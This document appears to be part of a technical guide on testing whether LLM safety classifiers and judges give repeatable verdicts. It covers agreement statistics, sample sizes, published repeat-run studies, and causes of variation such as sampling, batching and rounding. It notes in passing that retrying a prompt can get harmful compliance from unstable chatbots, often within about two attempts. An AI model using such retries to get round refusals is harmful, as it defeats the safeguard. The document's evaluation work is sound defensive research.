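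### Measures of agreement

The most useful single measure is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs with different outcomes. The shop's question about cleaners received seven "harmful" and three "safe" verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree, or 47%. The formula 2q(1 − q) gives 42% for q = 0.7. It is lower because it also counts pairs of each run with itself, which always agree. The operator calculates the share for each input, then averages the shares.

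The flip rate is the share of inputs whose verdict changes at least once over a stated number of runs. It rises with the number of runs, even if the estimator stays the same. An input with flag probability q gets at least two different verdicts in n runs with probability:

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each independent run has a probability q of 0.9 of returning one of two possible verdicts, the chance that the runs don't all agree is 18% for two runs, 41% for five and 65% for ten. So a flip rate from ten runs can't be compared with one from two, and a flip rate reported without the number of runs means very little.

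Modal agreement is the share of runs that return an input's most common verdict, which is 70% for the cleaners question. It tends to look high even when some verdicts vary between runs. In the eight-run test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, average modal agreement was 97.7%, but only 91.1% of the transcripts received the same verdict in all eight runs.

Published papers don't use these terms consistently. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a language model choose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt at temperature zero. It reports a "flip rate" of 6.4%, which is pairwise disagreement. The verdict changed at least once on 20% of the prompts, and either number fairly describes the same 500 verdicts.

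Averages also hide the inputs whose verdicts vary most. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared answers to 29 tasks at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rate was about 14%, but one judge reached 56% on a reasoning task. Ten runs split five to five would give that rate, since 25 of the 45 pairs of runs would disagree. A test report should therefore list the inputs with the highest flip rates and the verdict counts for each.

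Pairwise disagreement is practical because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of runs. When Weng and colleagues went from three runs per transcript to six, pairwise disagreement changed by at most 0.4 percentage points for any judge. They recommend six runs if the results for single inputs matter most. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate for one input. If seven out of ten verdicts are "harmful", the 95% confidence interval for q, the probability of a "harmful" verdict on that input, runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

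### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Many papers report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct the agreement between two runs for chance, using the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For kappa, chance agreement is what the two runs would reach if each kept its overall share of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "harmful" verdicts across the two runs. This estimate is small when nearly all verdicts are the same.

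The two measures can diverge widely. Each column below describes two runs over 1,000 inputs, with the two disagreements going in opposite directions.

| | Harmful verdicts rare | Harmful verdicts half |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs "harmful" | 1 | 499 |
| Both runs "safe" | 997 | 499 |
| Runs disagree | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| AC1 | 0.998 | 0.996 |

When harmful verdicts are rare, two runs can agree on almost every input by chance. If each run flagged 2 inputs in 1,000 at random, they would agree on 99.6% of inputs. The actual agreement of 99.8% is halfway between that and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.50.

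*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found this pattern in real verdicts. Four language models checked computer-written career statements against a list of yes/no questions at temperature zero. For the question about an active verb in the headline, agreement over 25 runs was 99.8%, while kappa was 0.58 and AC1 was 0.997. Over all 90 runs, agreement was still 99.8%, but kappa fell to 0.52. Shergadwala calls such low kappa values statistical artifacts of lopsided verdicts and prefers AC1.

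For a harm gate, though, the low kappa can be a useful warning. In the table's left-hand column, each run flagged two inputs, but the runs had only one flagged input in common. If harmful inputs are rare, the operator cares most about this disagreement, which an AC1 of 0.998 conceals. Reporting pairwise disagreement separately for harmful and harmless inputs is simpler and needs no correction for chance.

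Kappa is undefined when every run returns the same verdict on every input, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Shergadwala counted those cases as 1.0, which is reasonable, but an author who left them out would report a lower average from the same data. Kappa also changes with the mix of harmful and harmless inputs, so kappas from different test sets aren't comparable.

### A steady total can hide flips

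Operators often watch the share of inputs that a gate flags each day. This share can stay almost the same while individual verdicts keep changing, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 inputs always get the same verdict, and the other 50 each have a 50% chance of being flagged in any run (q = 0.5). The number flagged among those 50 averages 25, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The total flag rate therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points, even though any two runs give different verdicts on about 25 inputs.

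In general, if inputs vary independently of each other, the expected number of flips between two runs is twice the variance of the number flagged, here 2 × 12.5. This rule gives a rough estimate of flips for papers that report only totals. Waibl and colleagues describe run-to-run variance as negligible because the standard deviation of accuracy over five runs was at most 0.74 percentage points in any configuration. They are right for the purpose of ranking systems by detection rate, but on 1,400 prompts, 0.74 points is about 10 prompts, which would correspond to about 200 flips between two runs. That estimate applies only to the least steady configuration, and a standard deviation from five runs is imprecise, so the true number could be a good deal lower and can't be determined from the published total.

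Other studies show the same contrast. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the same model scored better in all ten runs despite the changes on a fifth of the prompts, though the paper warns that such changes matter when two models are close. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the main rates moved by less than one percentage point when the analysis drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each transcript. Steady overall rates were enough for that study's conclusions, but a gate acts on one input at a time, so the repeatability of each verdict matters.

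### How many inputs to test

If a test finds no flips in n independent inputs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 inputs with no flips.

The same bound applies to wrong verdicts. Waibl and colleagues note that finding no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. Their interval is slightly more cautious than 3/n, which would give 1.0%. They add that a tighter bound requires more prompts, "not more repetitions".

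An operator with a budget of 6,000 calls could send 3,000 inputs twice each or 100 inputs 60 times each. If no verdict flips, the larger set implies that at most about 0.1% of inputs would get different verdicts on two runs. The smaller set tests its 100 inputs much more strictly, but up to 3% of the traffic could still get inconsistent verdicts. Many runs are worthwhile for borderline inputs, where the operator wants to know q itself. A sensible plan for the shop would be to send 3,000 inputs from traffic twice each and another 200 borderline inputs ten times each, for a total of 8,000 calls.

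The limits on q set earlier translate into test sizes in the same way, with one run on each labelled input and no errors allowed:

| Gate | Harmful inputs needed | Harmless inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot | 120 | 600 |
| Agent that can delete company data | 3,000 | 60,000 |

With these sizes, the operator can check the average error per run. The operator still needs repeated runs to find out whether the errors are consistent or random, and therefore how many more errors resubmission would add.

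A good estimator can fail a test that allows no flips. If its true flip rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, it has a 22% chance of producing no flips in 3,000 inputs. Allowing one flip raises the required number of inputs to about 4,750 and the chance of passing to about 31%. The operator has to set the number of allowed flips before testing, because adding inputs until the result looks acceptable invalidates the bound.

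All of this assumes that the inputs are unrelated. One of the jailbreak collections that Waibl and colleagues used has 9,069 prompts, but its harmful prompts are all disguised versions of ten requests. They calculate that about 53 of these prompts provide as much information about the detection rate as one unrelated prompt. The agent's 60,000 harmless steps raise the same problem if they come from 60 tasks of 1,000 steps each.

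If some inputs flip, the operator can calculate an interval for the rate by resampling. The computer draws inputs at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Weng and colleagues stress that each draw has to take an input with all its runs. Drawing single verdicts would treat ten runs on one question as ten independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. If the inputs include variants of the same request, each draw should take all the variants together.

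## What repeated-run tests have found

Published repeat tests have produced very different results. Some safety classifiers caught the same number of harmful texts in all five runs, while four small chatbots changed how they responded to 18–28% of harmful prompts. The studies used different models, texts and settings, and counted changes in different ways, so their figures may not hold for a test with a different design.

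### Moderation systems on clear-cut texts

Waibl and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They gave 24 systems 1,400 user requests (1,100 harmful) and 23 systems 1,300 chatbot answers (1,000 harmful). Almost every system judged its whole set five times, at temperature zero if the provider allowed it. OpenAI's GPT-5 models ran at their default setting.

Besides the maximum standard deviation of 0.74 points mentioned earlier, the paper gives most systems a margin for run-to-run variation, which is half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average detection rate. These are some of the results for harmful requests:

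| System | Type | Detected | Run-to-run margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Trained classifier | 94.9% | ±0.0 |
| WildGuard | Trained classifier | 92.5% | ±0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Trained classifier | 18.3% | ±0.0 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Trained classifier | 74.1% | ±0.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained classifier | 70.4% | ±0.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | General model | 90.4% | ±0.4 |
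| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 74.0% | ±0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | ±0.6 |
| X-Guard | Trained classifier | 83.1% | ±0.9 |

A margin of ±0.0 means that a system caught the same number of harmful requests in all five runs, because one extra catch in a single run would have produced a margin that rounded to ±0.1. Four classifiers (the three in the table and IBM's Granite Guardian) had this margin on both requests and answers. Each category of harm had 100 texts, and these classifiers' average detection rates were whole numbers in every category, as we would expect if no verdict on a harmful text ever changed. GPT-5.2's averages were fractional in eight of the 11 categories of harmful requests, so at least one of its verdicts changed in each of those eight.

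ShieldGemma was as steady as any system in the test, yet it missed more than four-fifths of the harmful requests.

The totals give only a rough estimate of how many verdicts changed for the less steady systems. GPT-5.2's margin corresponds to a standard deviation of about five requests out of 1,100. Doubling the variance, as before, gives about 56 flips between two runs, or 5% of the harmful requests. Because there were only five runs, the true number could be as low as 20 or as high as several hundred.

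Waibl and colleagues call this run-to-run variation negligible because it hardly matters for comparing products. They tested whether the differences between the five best systems on each set were statistically significant, and each comparison gave the same result in all five runs. For every system, the variation between runs was smaller than the uncertainty from having only about 1,000 harmful texts. For GPT-5.2, the interval that accounts for the size of the set is 87.6% to 91.2%, about three times as wide as the interval from repeated runs.

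Someone testing a gate should expect more variation than this, because the texts were clear-cut and the steadiest classifiers ran on a single graphics processor under the researchers' control, a more uniform environment than a busy commercial service.

Missing verdicts varied more than detection rates did, as the earlier example of gpt-oss-20b showed. In an average run, that model wrote a refusal instead of a label for 224 requests, ran out of space on 46 and gave an unreadable reply to six. Waibl and colleagues consider a system that declines a fifth of its requests unusable, however accurate it is on the rest. The problem is avoidable, since every text got a label in 32 of the 47 combinations of system and text set, and some systems, including the larger gpt-oss-120b, labelled everything.

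### General models on borderline texts

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine general models on texts that are hard to judge. The models did 14 tasks, most with 100 texts each. Eight tasks concerned safety or toxicity. In the others, the models judged whether a chatbot had hedged or refused when asked about politics, or whether an AI had written a text.

The researchers sent each text ten times without changing anything, at temperature zero if the model accepted that setting. Averaged over the datasets, the rate of changed verdicts was 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus, between 2.1% and 6.4% for seven other models, and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, nearly four times the rate of Grok-4.1 without reasoning. The three models that reasoned before answering had three of the four highest rates. This suggests that reasoning may make verdicts less repeatable, but apart from the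 two Groks, the models differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

The paper defines the rate in two ways. In a worked example, it is the share of repeated runs that differ from an initial run, but in the description of results by task, it is the rate of any change across ten runs. Two runs of GPT-5.2 would disagree on about 6.4% of texts under the first definition, but on only 1.3–3.6% under the second. The second range is lower because even when a text's verdict changes within ten runs, many pairs of those runs still agree. Pairs disagree 20% of the time if one verdict in ten differs, and 56% of the time if the verdicts split evenly. Testers who want to compare their results with these should calculate both rates.

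The average over all tasks is also a poor guide for a harm gate. The judges almost never changed their verdicts on hedging, for example, which pulls the average down. On the four safety and toxicity datasets, when the models had to answer yes or no, the rates were:

| Dataset | What the models judged | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Safety of chatbot answers | 9.0% |
| WildGuard | Safety of chatbot answers | 6.4% |
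| ToxiGen | Toxicity of statements about groups of people | 5.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations in which people tried to provoke harm | 3.2% |

When the models rated the same kinds of text from 1 to 5, the rates of change were lower, between 1.1% and 4.3%. This doesn't show that ratings are steadier, because the researchers counted a change only if the rating moved by at least two points. A filter that blocks everything rated 3 or higher would change its decision when a rating moved from 2 to 3, but the researchers wouldn't have counted that change.

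The researchers measured all these rates on texts they chose because judges were likely to be unsure about them. For example, the only WildGuard answers they used were ones in which a chatbot had complied with an adversarial prompt. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such texts, so an operator should expect a lower overall rate.

Models may also be less consistent on texts that people disagree about. In another part of the study, the researchers argued against the models' verdicts, and the models changed their verdicts about ten percentage points more often on texts that had split the human annotators. The pattern may not hold when a model simply judges the same text again. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, they found little connection between human disagreement and unstable verdicts for most of their judges. Human disagreement is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates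 for a test set of borderline texts, but an operator shouldn't assume that texts on which people agree will get consistent verdicts.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent unaltered inputs two more times. Prompted general models changed 4.0–8.6% of their decisions. Jev changed 1.0% on moderation, and neither Jev nor Llama Guard 3 changed any on phishing emails.

### Chatbots that refuse once and comply the next time

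The highest published flip rates in this area come from a study of chatbots' refusals, not their harm verdicts. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

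Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label over the 20 responses. These totals combine four temperatures, whereas a live gate would normally use one. The results at a single temperature are more useful, and they show the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in five responses:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
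|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the first row comes from plain repeats. More than half of the average increase happens between 0 and 0.3, so lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 gives less than half of the available improvement.

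Many of the changes were small. When Larsen recalculated the results with only two labels, the average flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal. These figures imply that only about 4% of prompts received both an outright refusal and full compliance. About 13.5% received a mix of refusals and partial help, and about 7% received a mix of partial help and full compliance. An operator who tests a judge with a middle category such as "borderline" should do the same calculation, because only changes that cross the gate's dividing line affect what it lets through.

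The choice of judge also affects the flip rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 27% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the average flip rate for two of the models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole difference as judge error, since this step also removes ambiguous responses that really varied. However, some flips certainly came from the judge, because it sometimes gave different labels to identical responses.

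Flips were concentrated in certain subjects. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the contrast is large. Larsen suggests that the models' training left it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. If that is right, an operator should look for flips first in the areas where the gate's own policy is vague.

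Instability also helps people who resend a prompt until a model complies. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For the median combination among these 454, getting full compliance would take two attempts on average.

Larsen also estimated how many responses a tester needs, using Llama 3.1 8B only. The measure is how often the majority label from a few responses matches the majority from all five at the same temperature:

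| Temperature | One response | Three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen recommends one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. If a test mixes temperatures, ten responses match the majority of all 20 on 97.8% of prompts. These figures are somewhat inflated because the sampled responses are part of the majority they are compared with. For example, comparing all five responses with their own majority always gives a 100% match.

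This advice is enough for a benchmark, which needs a good estimate of how often a model refuses, but not for approving a gate. Even at temperature zero, a single response differed from the majority on 13 prompts in 1,000, while the earlier example of an agent that can delete company data allowed only one miss in 1,000.

Larsen's refusal rates can't substitute for the flip rate of a harm estimator, because a chatbot composes a whole answer from many possible ones, while an estimator usually chooses between two labels for a fixed text. The results still matter to an operator whose gate checks the chatbot's answers. When a user repeats a prompt, the chatbot may write a different answer, so the gate receives a different text and its verdict can change even if the estimator is perfectly repeatable. A test that reuses stored answers, as Waibl and colleagues' does, leaves out this variation. An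 operator who wants to know what users will experience also needs some tests in which the chatbot writes a new answer each time.

### Why "negligible variance" and "frequent flips" are both right

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies count. Suppose an estimator always catches 970 of 1,000 harmful inputs and decides the other 30 as if by coin toss. All of the following would be true of it:

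| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the detection rate between runs | 0.27 points |
| Inputs with different verdicts in two runs | 1.5% |
| Inputs whose verdict changes at least once in ten runs | 3% |
| The same, for 100 difficult inputs that include all 30 | 30% |

An author could fairly describe this estimator's variance as negligible or report that its judgments flip on nearly a third of difficult inputs. Waibl and colleagues used the kind of measure in the top row. Larsen counted any change across multiple responses, and the Meta researchers selected difficult texts, although their models were much steadier than the estimator in the bottom row.

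Counting methods don't explain all the differences in results, because some systems are steadier than others. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard seem not to have changed any verdicts on clearly harmful texts in five runs. The general models in the same test, scored the same way on the same texts, varied by a few tenths of a point. X-Guard shows that a trained classifier isn't always steady, so operators still have to test the one they use.

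### What the results mean for a gate

A gate acts on one input at a time, so flips matter more than steady totals. Flips on borderline texts may be less of a concern, because if reasonable people disagree about whether a text is harmful, neither verdict is clearly wrong, and letting it through half the time may do little damage. This is a good argument for the shop's chatbot, where the worst result is usually an annoyed customer, but a weaker one for an agent with access to company data. People may disagree about whether a command is risky because they can't tell what it will do, and it can still be destructive.

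The published rates allow a first guess at how often random variation affects a gate's verdicts. Suppose a tenth of the gate's inputs are borderline, roughly the share of ambiguous transcripts in Weng and colleagues' main collection. Suppose also that two runs disagree on 5.9% of those, the average of the four yes/no rates from *Jagged Judges*, and never on the rest. They would then disagree on about 0.6% of all inputs. If each input's more common verdict is right, random variation alone would make between 0.3% and 0.6% of single verdicts wrong.

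For the shop, that is well within the 2.5% of harmful questions that may get through on any one try, but it could use up the entire 0.5% allowance for harmless questions wrongly stopped. For the agent that can delete data, it is three to six times the permitted miss rate, so an operator with such a gate should plan from the start for a steadier estimator or more than one verdict per action.

Consistent errors may be a bigger problem than random variation. Qwen3Guard had the highest detection rate on requests and showed no visible variation, but it missed 5.1% of plainly harmful requests, apparently the same ones every time. On a single submission, these consistent misses are about ten times as common as the estimated random errors, though resubmission would narrow the gap.

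## Finding where the variation comes from

When a test finds flips, the operator needs to know their source, because a fix for one source may do nothing for another. For example, lowering the temperature won't help a gate whose code misreads the judge's replies. The practical method is to rule out one source at a time, starting with sampling, which the operator can test by changing a setting. The next sources to check are, in order, the arithmetic of the chips that run the model, any second model that labels the results, and the rest of the system that delivers the verdict.

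### Sampling and near-ties

Suppose a judge answers with one word and gives "safe" a probability of 0.52 and "unsafe" 0.48. Two runs at a temperature of 1 would disagree about half the time, compared with 4% if the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02. At temperature zero, both runs would answer "safe".

To test whether sampling causes the variation, the operator repeats the same inputs at temperature zero and changes nothing else. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports this comparison for its two judges. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell by less than half, from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still varied on 7 of the 29 tasks, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

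Some models don't accept a temperature setting, and a fixed seed may not be available as a substitute. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers either offer no control over the seed or don't preserve identical results when their infrastructure changes. An operator who uses such a model can't separate sampling from the other sources of variation by fixing these settings.

### Reasoning before the verdict

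A near-tie long before the verdict can decide it. In the earlier question about cleaners, suppose the judge's explanation opens with chlorine gas on 60% of runs, and the verdict is "harmful" on 95% of those runs. On the other 40%, the explanation opens with household safety, and the verdict is "harmful" on 10% of those runs. The flag probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61, so two runs disagree 48% of the time.

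A tester who looked only at the verdict word would miss the cause of the variation, because one label always has a probability of at least 0.90 by the time the judge reaches that word. *Jagged Judges* therefore describes the verdict word's probability as a rough guide to confidence if the verdict comes first, and notes that many providers no longer reveal such probabilities.

The tester can check whether the explanation causes the variation by saving one explanation, placing it before the verdict on every run, and letting the judge write only the label. If the labels now agree, the variation came from the explanation. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) similarly stopped a reply just before a verdict, replaced some of the preceding text and read off the new probabilities. If the provider doesn't let the tester insert a saved explanation, the tester can ask for the verdict alone,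 but that also changes the prompt.

Asking a judge for a verdict without an explanation doesn't reliably make it steadier. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to give a verdict directly were generally less consistent across related comparisons. On the harder comparisons, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed about the same or improved slightly. Runs can diverge at more points when the model writes an explanation, but explaining can also help it settle a question it would otherwise partly guess at. The operator has to find out which effect is larger for the judge in use.

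### Arithmetic at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a different word can appear only if the model's probabilities change. These probabilities change slightly from run to run because computers round numbers.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and a language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every word it writes. In a demonstration in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

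The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together in a batch, because its software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is with other customers' requests, which a customer can't see or control.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested calculations on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The result for a given row of numbers changed only when the company changed how many other rows the chip processed with it. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. A common explanation for the variation is that a GPU's parallel cores can finish in an unpredictable order, but the company found that this isn't the cause in ordinary use.

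To test the effect on text, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The model computes each new word from all the words before it, so one small difference led to others. When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

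The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company hadn't put much work into speed. Later methods reduce the slowdown by rechecking only the riskiest words.

For this prompt, replies cut off after 100 tokens would have shown no variation. Rounding is therefore much less likely to affect a judge that writes only a label than one that writes a page before the label.

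### How often rounding changes a verdict

Later experiments show that rounding matters mostly when a model's top word choices are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in batches of different sizes and found that word probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 moved much less.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's choice of next word at 32,640 points when it processed each text alone and when it processed the texts in batches of 32. The choice changed at 62 points, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of points where the two leading words were closest in probability, with odds of about 51 to 49 or closer. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, so the researchers concluded that batching caused the changes.

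The number format determines how close two options must be for rounding to change the choice. In a comparison on one GPU, batching changed 45 choices in float16, a common 16-bit format, and 320 in bfloat16, which is the same size but keeps fewer digits. It changed none in a 32-bit format. With bfloat16, 99.9% of the shifts were too small to reverse a lead wider than about 59 to 41. So if a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.98, rounding at that word should not change the verdict, but it could still change an explanation written before it.

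Explanations are more likely than short verdicts to vary between runs because they contain more words. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models in bfloat16 and found that batching changed 0.3–1.3% of token choices, counting only up to the first difference in each text. At 0.5% per token, and assuming tokens are independent, a 200-token explanation has a 63% chance of changing somewhere, compared with 0.5% for a one-token verdict. Each change in wording could alter the conclusion, though most don't.

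Xie and Alanwar measured how batching prompts affects verdicts. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social media comments for harm and graded 2,000 student answers, with 25 items in each prompt. Running the same prompts one at a time instead of in batches changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions.

A different kind of batching, putting several items in one prompt, had a much larger effect. Randomly reassigning the items to prompts, which gave each item a new position and new neighbours, changed 11–22% of decisions. Rounding can't explain most of this. By the time the model reaches the twelfth comment, it has read the other 24 and written 11 verdicts, and both influence its next verdict. Swapping in the verdicts from another prompt changed 7–23% of decisions, and swapping in the texts from another prompt changed 9–26%. Operators who pack several requests into one call to save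 money should test them in separate calls before looking for a hardware cause.

The same paper explains why small changes in scores can flip so many decisions. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at their median. A disturbance that accounts for 1% of the variance in the scores flips 4.5% of the decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips 14.4%. The share of flipped decisions grows roughly with the square root of the disturbance's variance, so averaging the scores from four independent runs only about halves that share.

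### An experiment that isolates the batch

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows how to confirm that batching is the cause. The study is mostly about chatbots' refusals, but the method works for verdicts too. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed with the batch in an earlier screening and reran each on the same machine in two modes of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In the standard mode, 22 labels flipped. In the mode that keeps the order of additions fixed, no labels flipped and no reply's wording changed.

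The model, the prompts and the machine were the same in both modes, so the standard mode's sensitivity to batching must have caused those 22 flips. They are weak evidence of how common such flips are, because Kadadekar had picked the cases for their sensitivity and the three models were small (1 to 3 billion parameters).

Test inputs should be as long as the live ones, because input length can affect whether batching causes numerical shifts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no shifts at any batch size with texts of 512 tokens. With 384 tokens, more than half of the word choices shifted slightly in batches of 8 or 16, but none did in batches of 32. A tester who used only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that batching was harmless.

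The other source is prefix caching, in which a server stores its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies requests sent one at a time, whose results can still differ depending on whether the server reused stored calculations. This is likely to affect harm judges, because their prompts usually all open with the same policy. To rule it out, the tester has to turn off prefix caching.

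### The model that labels the answer

When a judge model labels a chatbot's answers, either model can cause a label to change. The simplest way to separate the two causes is to look at cases where the chatbot wrote exactly the same answer each time.

Larsen ran this check on the refusal study's responses at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 of the 876 prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 sets from Llama and 9 of the 154 from Qwen. Since the responses within each set were identical, the variation in labels must have come from the judge.

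The judge alone caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero. The true number is probably higher, because the check leaves out the 722 prompts for which Qwen's responses differed in any way, and the judge may have been inconsistent on those too. If it gave mixed labels at the same rate on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 mixed sets, but texts that repeat exactly may be easier or harder to label than the rest. Five labels also may not reveal an inconsistent judge, since one that returns its usual label 95% of the time will give five matching labels in 77% of cases.

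Part of the judge's variation was probably avoidable, because Larsen left Claude at its default temperature of 1.0. Across all the temperatures used to generate the responses, Claude gave different judgments on 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses and 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses. Claude's own temperature was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. A judge's noise depends on the responses it evaluates, so an operator should measure it on the kind the gate will receive.

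Relabelling stored answers doesn't expose every labelling fault. In Kadadekar's initial screening, automated scoring flagged 63 cases in which the label had changed with the batch. A single reviewer read them and found that the chatbot's behaviour had changed in only 17. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that received a different label. A scorer that always gives the same text the same label can still make these errors, so someone has to read a sample of the answers whose labels changed.

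### Hardware, routing, filters and parsing

The remaining source of variation is the system around the model, which an outside customer can observe only in part. Different machines can give different results even when each one is consistent. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the number and type of GPUs changed the output of reasoning models at temperature zero. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no batch effect on an Apple chip for the same operation that changed 0.19% of word choices on an Nvidia chip. If a provider spreads a customer's calls over several kinds of machine, the customer may see flips that wouldn't occur on any one of them.

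The serving software can also affect results. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only this software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open model can perform differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in how they format prompts, store numbers and run the model. Comparing two providers can show that their services differ but can't identify the reason.

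Routing inside the model is another possible source of variation. Many large models contain smaller networks, called experts, and route each word to only a few of them. According to the same paper, the choice of experts can vary with server load and tiny numerical differences.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* shows that total variation can differ widely even on one cloud platform. In its full test at temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5% and 10%. The paper suggests batching, expert routing and hardware differences as causes, but its experiments couldn't separate them. Customers can usually measure only the combined effect too.

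A judge can also appear to change its verdict because the provider's safety filter blocked a request on one run but not the next. The logged stop reason for each reply will show which runs the filter blocked.

The last source is the operator's code, which extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. Larsen's code took the first occurrence of "REFUSE", "PARTIAL" or "COMPLY", ignoring case. It would classify "The assistant did not refuse, so the label is COMPLY" as a refusal. Code like this always extracts the same verdict from the same reply, but a change in the judge's wording can change the verdict even when the meaning stays the same.

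A reply can end before it reaches a verdict. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the replies hit the length limit first. The paper attributes this to a fault that made the model repeat itself, and requiring a fixed reply format almost eliminated the failures. Some studies use another model to read the verdict, as *Jagged Judges* did with GPT-5, and that model's own variation then becomes part of the measured flip rate.

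### Tests for each source

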